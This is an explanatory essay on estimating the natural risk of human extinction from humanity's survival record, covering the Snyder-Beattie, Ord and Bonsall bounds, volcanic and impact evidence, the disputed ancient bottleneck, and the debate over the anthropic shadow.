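# Base rates of human extinction and the anthropic shadow objection

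## What does humanity's survival say about the natural risk of extinction?

Human extinction would be the death of every member of *Homo sapiens*, the only human species still alive. Natural risks, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption, exist without human technology. Anthropogenic risks, such as nuclear war or advanced artificial intelligence, are created by human activity. The distant past provides evidence about natural risks because earlier humans lived with them for hundreds of thousands of years, but it provides almost none about dangers that arose in the last century.

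Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often an event happens in a comparison class of similar cases. An insurer estimating the chance that a particular house will burn down this year starts with the share of similar houses that burned down in past years, then adjusts from there. Human extinction has no obvious comparison class because it has never happened. More than 99% of all species that ever existed have died out, but that figure covers organisms of every kind and gives no yearly rate for humans.

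### Why use survival time

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, tried to put an upper limit on the natural risk of extinction without any example of human extinction to study. One option was to list the known hazards, estimate how often each occurs and how likely it is to kill everyone, and add up the results. They objected that the individual probabilities are very uncertain and that the list may be incomplete. A list from 1950, for instance, would have left out gamma-ray bursts, which astronomers had not yet discovered.

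Humanity's survival record, meaning the length of time humans have existed without dying out, gives an upper bound on the natural risk of extinction. Every natural hazard, known or unknown, could have ended humanity during that time, so the bound covers them all. A long record is evidence against high extinction rates, but it can hardly distinguish one low rate from another. Humans would be likely to last 200,000 years whether the annual risk were one in a million (an 82% chance of survival) or one in a billion (above 99.9%).

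### Deriving the bound

The basic model assumes a constant extinction rate, μ, which is the chance of extinction per year. Studies of how long groups of species last in the fossil record support this as an approximation. The chance of surviving one year is then 1 − μ, and the chance of surviving t years in a row is (1 − μ) multiplied by itself t times. For small μ this is very nearly

P(survive t years) = e^(−μt).

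Suppose μ were 1 in 10,000 per year. Over 200,000 years the exponent would be −20, and the chance of surviving that long would be about 1 in 485 million. Humans did survive that long, so a rate this high fits the evidence very badly.

To turn this into a bound, choose a probability L so low that rates which make survival less likely than L no longer seem credible. Setting e^(−μt) = L and solving for μ gives

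μ = ln(1/L) / t.

The authors took t = 200,000 years, a conservative age for *Homo sapiens* that rests on fossils from Ethiopia, and used two main values of L:

- With L = 0.1, μ = 2.303 / 200,000 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 87,000 a year.
- With L = one in a million, μ = 13.816 / 200,000 = 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 14,000 a year.

Over a century, these rates amount to a risk of roughly 0.12% (1 in 870) and 0.69% (1 in 145). The paper gives the tighter bound with "modest confidence" and the looser one with "near certainty".

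If the rate varied, the same calculation limits its average over the whole period. That average is a guide to the present only if natural risk has stayed level or fallen since. The authors argue that a larger population, a wider habitat and modern technology have reduced many natural dangers. The survival record might also be misleading because only survivors can look back on one.

### What a relative likelihood means

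L is a relative likelihood, the probability of the evidence under one extinction rate divided by its probability under a very low rate. The low rate in the paper is 10⁻⁸ per year, or one in 100 million, at which humans would have a 99.8% chance of lasting 200,000 years. Dividing by 0.998 changes almost nothing, so the derivation above omits that step.

A relative likelihood of 0.1 does not mean that the rate has a 10% chance of being true, because that chance also depends on how plausible the rate was before considering the survival record. Ten heads in a row are 1,024 times as probable from a two-headed coin as from a fair one, but someone who took the coin from a pocketful of ordinary change would still have good reason to think it fair, because two-headed coins are so rare. Similarly, someone who had thought a rate of 1 in 14,000 a million times more plausible than the baseline would regard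 the two as equally plausible after seeing 200,000 years of survival.

Getting a probability therefore takes a prior, a distribution that states how plausible each rate was beforehand. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats all values of μ alike. Bayes' rule then gives μ the probability density t·e^(−μt), and the chance that μ exceeds some value m is e^(−mt). Setting that chance to 5% gives

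m = ln(20) / t ≈ 3 / t.

For a survival time of 200,000 years, the 95% upper limit on the annual risk of extinction is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 67,000. With this particular prior, the relative likelihood of a given rate equals the probability that the true rate is higher, so 1 in 87,000 is the 90% limit.

A uniform prior is pessimistic because it gives the range from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 a thousand times the weight of the range from 1 in a million to 2 in a million. A prior that gives equal weight to each tenfold range between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² produces a 95% upper limit of about 1 in 230,000. The choice of prior changes the limit by a factor of three or four, and no reasonable choice makes rates like 1 in 1,000 a year plausible.

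### *Homo sapiens* or the whole genus?

The bound is inversely proportional to t, the length of the record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated the bound for four starting points.

| Survival record | Starting point | Yearly bound, relative likelihood 0.1 | Yearly bound, relative likelihood one in a million | Bound per century, relative likelihood 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 870 |
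| 315,000 years | Early modern human fossils, Morocco | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 588,000 years | Split from the Neanderthal line | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 2 million years | Origin of the genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 8,700 |

The figure of 1 in 870,000 is the most striking, but it needs the most careful interpretation because a genus survives as long as any one of its species does. *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* both died out during those two million years, while the genus survived. Only one species is left today, so the extinction of *Homo sapiens* would also end the genus.

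How much this matters depends on the kind of danger. An impact large enough to darken the sky would have affected every human species at once. Early *Homo* was less numerous and worse equipped than people are now, so the two-million-year record seems fair to use for sudden global catastrophes. Slower causes, such as a shift in local climate or competition from another species, can wipe out one human species but not another, so the record of *Homo sapiens* alone is the better guide to those.

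Genetic work has since made it harder to treat the longer record as the history of one population. Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025), in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, fitted models of population history to the genomes of living people. In their best-fitting model, two ancestral populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and mixed again about 300,000 years ago, contributing roughly 80% and 20% of present-day ancestry. While they were separate, for more than a million years, the loss of one population would not necessarily have ended the human line. This is a reason to base the main conclusion on the 200,000-year or 315,000-year record and treat the genus figure as a supplement.

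### Four checks against other evidence

If the bound is correct, both the extinction rates of similar species and the frequency of events capable of killing everyone should fall below it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested both predictions using evidence that depends much less on humans having survived.

The paper first gives extinction rates for mammals, which biologists express per million species-years. A rate of 1 means that, among a million species, one dies out each year on average. The paper's highest fossil estimate is a median of 1.8, equal to a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per year for a single species. Another fossil estimate, for mammals of the last 66 million years, is 0.4, and one for mammalian genera is 0.165. Methods based on the family trees of living species give 0.023 for mammals and 0.219 to 0.359 for primates, although critics dispute those methods.

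All of these rates are far below the bounds from the *Homo sapiens* record, but the highest, 1.8 per million, is above the genus bound of 1 in 870,000. At that rate, a lineage would have about a 3% chance of lasting two million years, so the rate is unlikely for *Homo* but not ruled out. Humans may be safer than a typical mammal because they are widespread and numerous and have a varied diet, though their large bodies and long generations may raise their risk.

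Other hominins, the group made up of humans and their extinct close relatives, are a closer comparison. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median hominin species spans about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps. If the extinction rate is constant, these medians imply yearly risks of about 1 in 890,000 and 1 in 1.4 million. Both are also well within the *Homo sapiens* bounds, though close to the genus bound. Part of the hominin rate may not count as natural, because *Homo sapiens* probably drove some of its relatives to extinction.

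The bound can also be checked against individual hazards, because a hazard that killed everyone each time it struck, and struck more often than the bound allows, would refute it. Asteroids at least 1 km across hit the Earth about once in 500,000 years, and those at least 5 km across about once in 6 million. Flood basalts, enormous lava outpourings that geologists link to several mass extinctions, occur about once in 32 million years. The estimates are once in 100 million years for dangerous supernovae, once in 170 million for dangerous gamma-ray bursts, and less than once in a billion for vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of space itself. Only the 1 km asteroids strike more often than once in 870,000 years, and impacts of that size would probably leave survivors. Impacts that throw up enough dust to seriously disrupt photosynthesis occur about once in 15 million years.

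Finally, mass extinctions are rare. Palaeontologists recognise five major ones in the past 541 million years, or fewer than one per 100 million years. Including 13 smaller events raises the frequency to about one per 30 million years.

The comparisons with mammals and hominins give estimates of the natural extinction rate, whereas the survival record gives only an upper limit. Most of these estimates put the risk for a species at around one in a million per year or lower. One in a million per year is about 1 in 10,000 per century.

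### Super-eruptions and Toba

Super-eruptions, which throw out at least 1,000 gigatonnes of material, fit the pattern less well. Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, estimated that they happen about once in 17,000 years, with a 95% interval from 5,200 to 48,000. An earlier paper, *The size and frequency of the largest explosive eruptions on Earth*, identified 42 in the past 36 million years, which is one per 860,000 years if the list is complete. The list is almost certainly incomplete, because the traces of old eruptions are easily lost or overlooked. Rougier and colleagues designed their method to allow for the missing eruptions.

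The 17,000-year figure implies an annual rate slightly below the loosest bound of 1 in 14,000, though Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mistakenly describe it as higher. The rate is about five times the 1 in 87,000 bound, and the rate at the short end of the interval exceeds both bounds. These rates conflict with the bounds only if a typical super-eruption would kill everyone. At one per 17,000 years, *Homo sapiens* has lived through about twelve super-eruptions. For the total risk to stay under 1 in 87,000 a year, the average super-eruption must have less than a 20% chance of causing extinction.

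The reply from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues focuses on Toba, a volcano in Sumatra whose eruption about 74,000 years ago was the most severe of the past two million years. Some researchers had argued that it caused a volcanic winter and nearly wiped out *Homo sapiens*. The reply cites African climate records that show no signs of a severe winter, and archaeological sites in South Africa where people thrived before and after the eruption. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit that a brief, severe catastrophe with a quick recovery could leave no trace in such evidence. They give more weight to the great apes, most of which show no population crash at the time, with eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans as possible exceptions.

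Later work has largely filled the gap that they conceded. Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, studied mud from Lake Chala, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania, where sediment forms a pair of light and dark layers each year. They found Toba's ash within one dark layer and could follow the lake's response season by season. The layers record a drought of less than two years and a cooling that probably did not exceed about 0.5°C. They conclude that the eruption is unlikely to have significantly affected people in Africa, but make an exception for places under thick ash, such as parts of India. Even there, Clarkson, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago*, found that people continued to live in the area through the eruption.

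Evidence from a much older period supports the same conclusion. *Volumetric extrusive rates of silicic supereruptions from the Afro-Arabian large igneous province* (Thines, Ukstins and colleagues, 2021) dated a rapid series of very large eruptions to about 30 million years ago and found that they caused no major global environmental change.

*Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years* (Wolff, Burke and colleagues, 2023) also provides a partial test of the frequency estimate. It used sulfate in polar ice to count 75 eruptions of magnitude 7 or more, or one per 2,700 years. This class starts at a tenth of the mass of a super-eruption. Rougier and colleagues estimated one per 1,200 years for the same class, as cited in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse*. Sulfate is an imperfect measure of eruption size, and the count does not isolate super-eruptions, but it gives no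 reason to think they occur more often than once in 17,000 years.

### Did human ancestors come close to extinction?

A population bottleneck occurs when a population shrinks to a small number of breeding members. A severe one would be a near miss, and near misses would suggest that the true extinction rate is close to the bound. Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, used a new statistical method, FitCoal, to analyse the genomes of 3,154 living people. They inferred that the ancestors of modern humans fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that level for about 117,000 years.

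Other geneticists doubt that this happened. FitCoal infers a population's history from how many genetic variants occur at each frequency, and very different histories can produce nearly the same counts. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, constructed a history with only a mild decline and gave FitCoal the counts that history would produce. FitCoal returned a sharp bottleneck, while two other methods recovered roughly the true history. They also pointed out that Hu and colleagues had found the bottleneck in African populations but not in others, although the two groups still shared their ancestors at the time. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, found that a model with the bottleneck fits the data worse than one without it.

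In its reply, *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations*, the original team (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared FitCoal with mushi, the program Deng and colleagues had used to construct their alternative history, and found FitCoal more accurate. In simulations that included a bottleneck, FitCoal detected it and mushi did not. The team also now finds the signal in both African and non-African populations, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026). The dispute remains open because the critics' main complaint was that FitCoal detects bottlenecks that never happened, and simulations that include a bottleneck can't test for that.

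Even if the bottleneck was real, it would change these estimates little. It would have happened more than 800,000 years ago, long before the record of *Homo sapiens* begins, so it would not affect the bounds of 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 14,000. It would matter more for the two-million-year record, but one near-extinction in that time is still compatible with a rate below 1 in 870,000 a year. The genus might also have survived the loss of that one population. Nick Ashton, an archaeologist at the British Museum, notes in Smithsonian Magazine's *Our Human Ancestors Very Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago, Genetics Suggest* that many sites in Africa and Eurasia date from the same period, which means that other humans were alive then in some numbers.

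## Why might survivors underestimate the risk of extinction?

People who study their own past can find traces of disasters that their ancestors survived, but never of one that wiped their ancestors out, so the worst outcomes are missing from the evidence, however common they are. This is an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Ćirković (2007) pointed out in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* that this effect makes the past a poor guide to the future. A catastrophe could still kill everyone alive today, even though they could never find one that deadly in their own past.

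Scientists often estimate how frequently asteroids strike or supervolcanoes erupt by counting past events. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that if the deadliest of those events would have prevented human existence, the count is too low and the danger is greater than it looks.

### The toy model

Suppose that a catastrophe had one chance to happen in some past period. It had a probability P of happening, and humans had a probability Q of surviving it if it did. Humans can then be alive today in two ways: the catastrophe did not happen (probability 1 − P), or it happened and they survived (probability PQ). By Bayes' rule, the chance that it happened, given that we exist, is the second probability divided by the sum of the two:

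P(catastrophe | we exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

This is never higher than P. The authors measure the gap with an "overconfidence parameter", η, which is the true probability divided by the probability given our existence:

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q.

Ćirković and colleagues use the example of an eruption on the scale of Toba, with a probability of P = 0.5 per million years and a Q = 0.1 chance that people survive it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have the eruption within a million years, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also be alive on the 500 planets that had no eruption, so only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 1 in 11, would have the eruption in their past. The true chance was 1 in 2, so they conclude that the actual probability is 5.5 times the initial estimate (η = 5.5).

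For a given Q, the effect is stronger for rarer events. If P were 1% instead of 50%, η would be 9.9, close to its maximum of 1/Q, which is 10 here. As Q approaches zero, η grows without limit. The authors conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone, such as vacuum collapse.

The figure of 5.5 describes what survivors would find in their past if the true probability were 1 in 2. Someone with a real geological record instead knows the past and wants to infer the probability. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this inference needs no correction.

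The 2010 paper also describes a longer history with N separate periods. In each period, a disaster happens with probability α and, if it happens, is lethal with probability β. The chance that observers exist at the end is (1 − αβ)^N. With the numbers from the Toba example (α = 0.5, β = 0.9) and four periods of a million years, about 9% of planets would still have observers. Those observers would find an average of 0.36 eruptions in their past, compared with the two expected from the true rate.

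In this model, the number of past disasters is also evidence about β, the chance that a disaster kills everyone. A history with no disasters gives no information about β, but two past disasters make a high β implausible. If β were 90%, the chance of surviving both would be only 1%.

### Which hazards does the shadow cover?

Ćirković and colleagues illustrate the general argument with a diagram that plots the severity of events against time, from the formation of the Earth to the present. A boundary slopes down towards the present, and events below it are compatible with people being alive now. The region above it is the anthropic shadow, which contains the past catastrophes that we could not find in our history because they would have prevented our existence.

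The boundary slopes because life takes time to recover. The Chicxulub impact, which geologists link to the extinction of the dinosaurs about 66 million years ago, left enough time for humans to evolve. The same impact two million years ago would probably have prevented that. An asteroid 100 km across would have prevented it at any time in the past 540 million years or so. The authors draw the boundary as a straight line but say its real shape could differ. They also stress that the shadow adds to ordinary losses of evidence, such as erosion, so correcting for erosion does not remove it.

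They give three conditions for a hazard to be affected:

- It could have destroyed humans or their ancestors.
- Its frequency is sufficiently uncertain.
- Estimates of its frequency rest largely on evidence from Earth.

Asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares all meet these conditions to some degree. They differ most on the third. Astronomers would see the same rate of supernovae in distant galaxies whether or not one had ever exploded near the Earth, so a rate based on those galaxies has much less of this bias. Similarly, telescope surveys count the asteroids in orbit now, and astronomers can use what they know about nearby stars to estimate how often one might pass close to the Sun. Ćirković and colleagues acknowledge that telescope surveys already matter more than craters for estimating the impact hazard. They leave open a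 faint possibility that telescopes have missed large, dark objects, in which case traces on Earth would be the main evidence for them.

Supervolcanoes are a harder case because the evidence about how often they erupt comes from Earth. However, the size of the bias depends on Q, and the 2010 paper relied on the older view that Toba nearly wiped out humanity. The evidence described earlier has weakened that view. If humans had a 90% chance of surviving such an eruption instead of 10%, η in the example would drop from 5.5 to 1.06.

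### Do impact craters show the shadow?

As a possible illustration, Ćirković and colleagues plotted the size of craters in the Earth Impact Database against their age. The plot showed no large, recent craters, and Chicxulub was the only clear outlier. This is the pattern the diagram predicts, but it could easily arise without any selection. For example, if impacts as large as Chicxulub happened once every 100 million years on average, there would be a 61% chance of none in the last 50 million years.

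Readers on the forum LessWrong examined the plot in a discussion titled *Anthropic shadow or the dark dusk of disaster*. One of them noted that the pattern depended heavily on two very large, old craters, then downloaded the database and plotted it again. The first attempts contained errors, such as reading an age range of 1,700 to 2,100 million years as a single, far larger number. In the corrected plot, the corner for large, recent craters was no longer empty. Craters since Chicxulub still declined mildly in size, mostly because of the three largest, and the last three million years showed no pattern. The commenter remained open to the idea but saw "only a faint sign of it" in the craters.

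Another commenter found a problem with the logarithmic scales used in an earlier version of the new plots. On such a scale, each step back in time covers ten times as many years as the one before, so it contains more craters and its largest crater is bigger. Craters scattered at random would therefore appear to shrink towards the present. This criticism does not apply to the original plot, which used an ordinary scale for time.

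A better test is to compare the Earth with the Moon, because the same population of asteroids has struck both, but the Moon's craters have no bearing on whether humans evolved. In 2010, Ćirković and colleagues thought this impractical because nobody could date enough lunar craters precisely, and most of the large ones came from an unusual period about four billion years ago. Mazrouei, Ghent and colleagues have since estimated the ages of 111 lunar craters at least 10 km across, in *Earth and Moon impact flux increased at the end of the Paleozoic* (2019). A large impact throws out boulders that break down over about a billion years, so older craters tend to have fewer. Boulders stay warmer than the surrounding soil at night, so the team used temperature measurements from a lunar orbiter to estimate how many remained around each crater.

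They then compared the results with 38 craters on Earth at least 20 km across. The two sets had very similar distributions of size and age, and both suggested that impacts became about 2.6 times as frequent around 290 million years ago. The study was not about the anthropic shadow, but a strong shadow should have left the Earth with fewer large, recent craters than expected from the Moon's record, and there was no sign of such a shortage.

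The match in ages is disputed. Hergarten, Wulf and Kenkmann (2019), in *Comment on "Earth and Moon impact flux increased at the end of the Paleozoic"*, argued that erosion could explain the apparent increase on Earth and that the one on the Moon might come from the way the team calibrated the ages. By removing old craters, erosion could hide a shortage of young ones. Bottke, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2026), in *An 800-Million-Year-Old Impact Shower on the Terrestrial Planets*, used a different dating method, counting the small craters that have formed on top of large ones. They found support for a real increase, a two- to threefold rise about 300 million years ago.

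Even a perfect match would provide little evidence about the very largest impacts. The Earth receives about 20 impacts for each one of similar size on the Moon, so an event that happens here every 100 million years happens there about once every two billion. The largest lunar crater of roughly the last 800 million years, Copernicus, is 93 km across, about half the width of Chicxulub. Counts of asteroids in orbit are therefore more useful than craters on either body for estimating the rate of impacts that could have prevented human existence. *Earth's Impact Events Through Geologic Time* explains that researchers already use both lunar craters and near-Earth asteroids to estimate the Earth's impact rate, because the record on Earth is incomplete for reasons other than survivorship bias.

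### How far could selection distort the survival record?

The 2010 paper is about counting catastrophes, but the same worry applies to how long humans have survived. Early humans could not date fossils or calculate extinction rates. If a species needs a long time to develop those abilities, any species that measures its own survival record will find a long one, even if the extinction rate is high and most similar species died out early.

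Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accepted that this bias was possible and tried to measure it. They use the term observerhood for the point at which a species can collect and analyse data on its own survival. Let T be the time at which humans die out and S the time at which they reach observerhood, both counted from the origin of the species. The original bound used the probability of surviving beyond the present, e^(−μt). The adjusted version uses the probability of surviving that long given that humans reach observerhood at all:

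P(T > t | T > S).

The answer depends on how observerhood arises, so they tried four models:

- **One step at a constant rate.** Observerhood arrives by chance, with the same probability θ each year. A single mutation that made complex language possible would fit this model.
- **One step at a rising rate.** The step becomes more likely over time, perhaps because the population grows. A number k controls how steeply the rate rises.
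- **Several steps.** A sequence of k developments in tools, language or culture must happen in order, each by chance.
- **A fixed wait.** Observerhood takes exactly τ years, with no variation.

In the first model, the adjusted likelihood works out as

e^(−μt) × [1 + (μ/θ)(1 − e^(−θt))].

The part in square brackets is the correction. If observerhood tends to come quickly, θ is large, the correction is close to 1 and the original result stands. If it tends to come very slowly, θ approaches zero and the whole expression approaches

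(1 + μt)e^(−μt).

This is the largest effect selection can have in the single-step model. The table shows how it changes the bounds for a record of 200,000 years.

| Average wait for observerhood | Yearly bound, relative likelihood 0.1 | Yearly bound, relative likelihood one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20,000 years | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 200,000 years | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
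| Extremely long (θ → 0) | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

(The paper labels the two middle rows with values of θ that would mean waits of 5,000 and 50,000 years. The results match the formula only with the waits given here.)

Even in the worst case, each bound rises by less than a factor of two, the tighter one from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000 a year and the looser one from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

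The limit exists because a high extinction rate leaves little time for observers to appear. Suppose the average species would last 1,000 years and would take a million years to produce observers. Only about one species in 1,000 would produce them before dying out, and those few would do so unusually early, after about 1,000 years on average, so their observers would look back on a short record. Humans look back on 200,000 years, which is still strong evidence against such a high rate.

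### Would observers always arrive late?

The bias grows if observerhood requires more steps, because even lucky survivors then need longer. When the steps are all very slow, the average wait among survivors is about k/μ years. With an extinction rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, two steps would take them about 2,000 years. The correction also gains a term for each extra step, so that for three steps the likelihood approaches

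e^(−μt) × [1 + μt + (μt)²/2 + (μt)³/6].

The bounds then weaken to about 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 9,400 a year. The factor-of-two ceiling therefore applies only to the single-step model, but a model with three steps still gives a useful bound.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues asked what would make a 200,000-year record typical even if the extinction rate were at their loosest bound, 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ a year. In the rising-rate model, k would have to be about 14, which gives survivors an average wait of 203,000 years. Of the species that became observers under those conditions, fewer than one in a trillion would do so within 10,000 years, and only about 1% within 100,000 years. The researchers think it is unrealistic to be so confident that observers would arrive late.

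The fixed wait takes this to its extreme. The adjusted likelihood becomes

e^(−μ(t − τ)),

so only the time since observerhood counts as evidence. If the wait were 190,000 years, humans would have just 10,000 years of informative survival, and the tighter bound would weaken from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 4,300 a year. If the wait were the full 200,000 years, the record would give no information about the extinction rate.

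Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this model because biological and cultural change always involves some chance. They consider an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year and a fixed wait of 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long is 1 in 485 million, as derived earlier, although the paper gives 1 in 200 million. Anyone who explains the survival record this way accepts that humanity survived against those odds, but rules out the possibility that people could have developed writing and science within 10,000 years. The researchers agree that such rapid development is very unlikely, but consider it far too confident to put the odds below 1 in 200 million.

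They also cite archaeological evidence that human development did not follow a fixed timetable. Symbolic art, ornaments and finely made blades became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but some communities in parts of Africa were already using pigments and advanced tools 164,000 years ago. This supports only indirectly the view that observers could have arrived much earlier than they did, because making art and better tools is not the same as being an observer, and an early start on one step does not show that the later steps could also have come early. The evidence is clearer against a rigid timetable than against a long sequence of slow steps.

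Other species provide a check that does not depend on any model of observers. If humans had survived the Toba eruption only by extraordinary luck, many animals whose survival was not necessary for human observers to exist should have died out or declined sharply at the same time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that there is no dramatic evidence of this, citing mainly the great apes.

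## Does the fact that we had to survive weaken the evidence?

Thomas, a philosopher at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, accepts that nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species but denies that this weakens the evidence. In his view, what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could easily have had different evidence.

### Why the two effects cancel

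Long survival is evidence that deadly events are rare. But the selection effect from the 2010 paper means survivors tend to observe a rate lower than the true one. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a good estimate.

For example, suppose that in the 2010 eruption model life has a Q = 0.1 chance of surviving each eruption, and that a planet's geological record shows 10 eruptions in 110 periods, none of which wiped out life. The observed frequency is 1 in 11. The 5.5-fold correction described earlier would raise the estimate of P, the true probability of an eruption per period, to 1 in 2.

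Life survives a single period with probability 1 − 0.9P, and all 110 with probability (1 − 0.9P)¹¹⁰. Among planets where life survives, the share of periods with an eruption is 1/101 if P = 1/11, and 1/11 if P = 1/2. These planets would therefore average about one eruption in the first case and ten in the second.

| Evidence | Probability if P = 1/11 | Probability if P = 1/2 | Which value it favours |
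|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives 110 periods | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 3.6 × 10²⁸ | 1/11, by 3 × 10²⁴ to 1 |
| Ten eruptions, given survival | 1 in 6 million | 13% | 1/2, by 8 × 10⁵ to 1 |
| Both together | 1 in 8 × 10¹⁰ | 1 in 3 × 10²⁹ | 1/11, by 4 × 10¹⁸ to 1 |

The 5.5-fold correction uses only the middle row. Thomas calls this a form of base-rate neglect, like diagnosing a patient from a test result while ignoring how common the disease is, though he says the 2010 paper's exact position is unclear to him.

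There is also a quicker way to see the result. The probability of the whole record is proportional to

P¹⁰ × (1 − P)¹⁰⁰ × Q¹⁰.

The last factor is the same for every value of P, so it doesn't change their relative likelihoods. The remaining factors give the formula for a coin that lands heads 10 times in 110 tosses, which peaks at P = 1/11. The deadliness of eruptions therefore affects how likely survival was, but not the estimate of how often eruptions happen.

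The same reasoning covers events that nobody could survive. If Q = 0, the record must show no eruptions, and Thomas says people should conclude that P is close to zero. Zero is probably a slight underestimate, but it would also be one for the chance of heads on a coin that had landed tails 1,000 times in a row.

### An observer on Mars

Thomas imagines two people, Jack and Jill. Jack lives on Earth, where a fatal eruption would have prevented him from existing. Jill studies Earth from Mars, which has no risk of extinction. She finds the same record as Jack, with some eruptions but no fatal ones. Because she could have found that life on Earth had ended, she can clearly treat its survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare.

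Jack and Jill can share almost everything they know, including the full history of both planets and the fact that both of them exist. Jack's only additional knowledge is that he is Jack. Thomas argues that, given only the evidence they share, each of them is equally likely to be Jack or Jill, whatever the eruption rate. Learning that he is Jack therefore gives him no reason to change his estimate of that rate.

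Jack, like Jill, had to find out that Earth had survived. He could take its survival for granted only once he knew he lived there, and before that, for all he knew, he might have been Jill.

### Why the fishing-net analogy misleads

The anthropic shadow seems plausible partly because it resembles cases where selection does destroy evidence. Suppose Sarah fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only longer fish. Her catch is almost no evidence about small fish, because the net would have let them through. Our history similarly seems to provide no evidence about extinctions.

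The analogy assumes that the size of the holes has nothing to do with the fish in the pond. Suppose instead that Sarah knows someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. Then the large holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either version, so that fact alone does not determine what she should believe. Jack's situation is closer to the second version, because an observer on Earth is more likely to exist if fatal eruptions are rare.

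Survivorship bias works the same way. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns little from the fact that none has had a fatal heart attack. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet.

### What the 2019 models left out

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to correct for selection by asking how probable it is that humans would survive 200,000 years, given that they become observers at some point. Thomas objects that this calculation assumes humans last long enough to become observers, when lasting that long is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. Thomas also objects that it leaves out a more specific fact we know, that humans became observers within those 200,000 years.

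With T for the time of extinction, S for the time of observerhood and t for the present, the full evidence is T ≥ t ≥ S. Its probability is

P(T ≥ t ≥ S) = F(t) × e^(−μt),

where F(t) is the chance that a species that survives for t years has become observers by then. For the natural risks in question, Thomas assumes that F(t) does not depend on the extinction rate, μ. It then multiplies the likelihood of every rate by the same number and drops out of the comparison.

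Suppose that only one surviving species in 1,000 becomes observers within 200,000 years. The evidence is then 1,000 times less probable under both an extinction rate of 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ a year and the baseline rate of 10⁻⁸ a year, so the relative likelihood of the higher rate is still one in a million.

This restores the original bound of 1 in 87,000 a year in all four observerhood models, replacing the weaker figures of 1 in 51,000, 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 4,300. Even a fixed wait of 200,000 years, which seemed to make the record worthless, has no effect on the bound. If humans needed that long to develop science, they also had to survive that long, and a high extinction rate would have made their survival very unlikely.

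### Green skies and Russian roulette

Toby Crisford had reached a similar conclusion in 2022 by imagining a catastrophe that never kills anyone but sometimes turns the sky permanently green. People who still see a blue sky after a million years would be wrong to argue, as the shadow argument does, that their record understates the danger because planets with blue skies have had fewer catastrophes than average. Once they have counted the catastrophes in their past, the colour of the sky is no further evidence about the rate.

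For the anthropic shadow objection to hold, existing would have to differ from seeing a blue sky in some way that matters. One proposal is that people should treat their own existence as certain, because they could never observe the alternative. Crisford replies with an example involving two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, play Russian roulette and survive. If your survival were not evidence about which gun you had, you would have no reason to prefer either gun for a second round. But a player who always switches survives both rounds only about once in 1,000 games, because they must survive a shot from each gun, while a player who keeps the same gun survives both rounds about half the time.

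Jonas Moss defended the proposal by distinguishing a bird's-eye view, which includes every outcome, from a worm's-eye view, which includes only the outcomes that leave someone alive. Moss argued that people in the scenario should use probabilities conditional on survival, which means using only the middle row of the table above. In the second round of roulette, however, a player who reasons this way treats survival as certain when learning about the guns but as uncertain when choosing between them. Moss agreed that this looked incoherent and later withdrew the objection.

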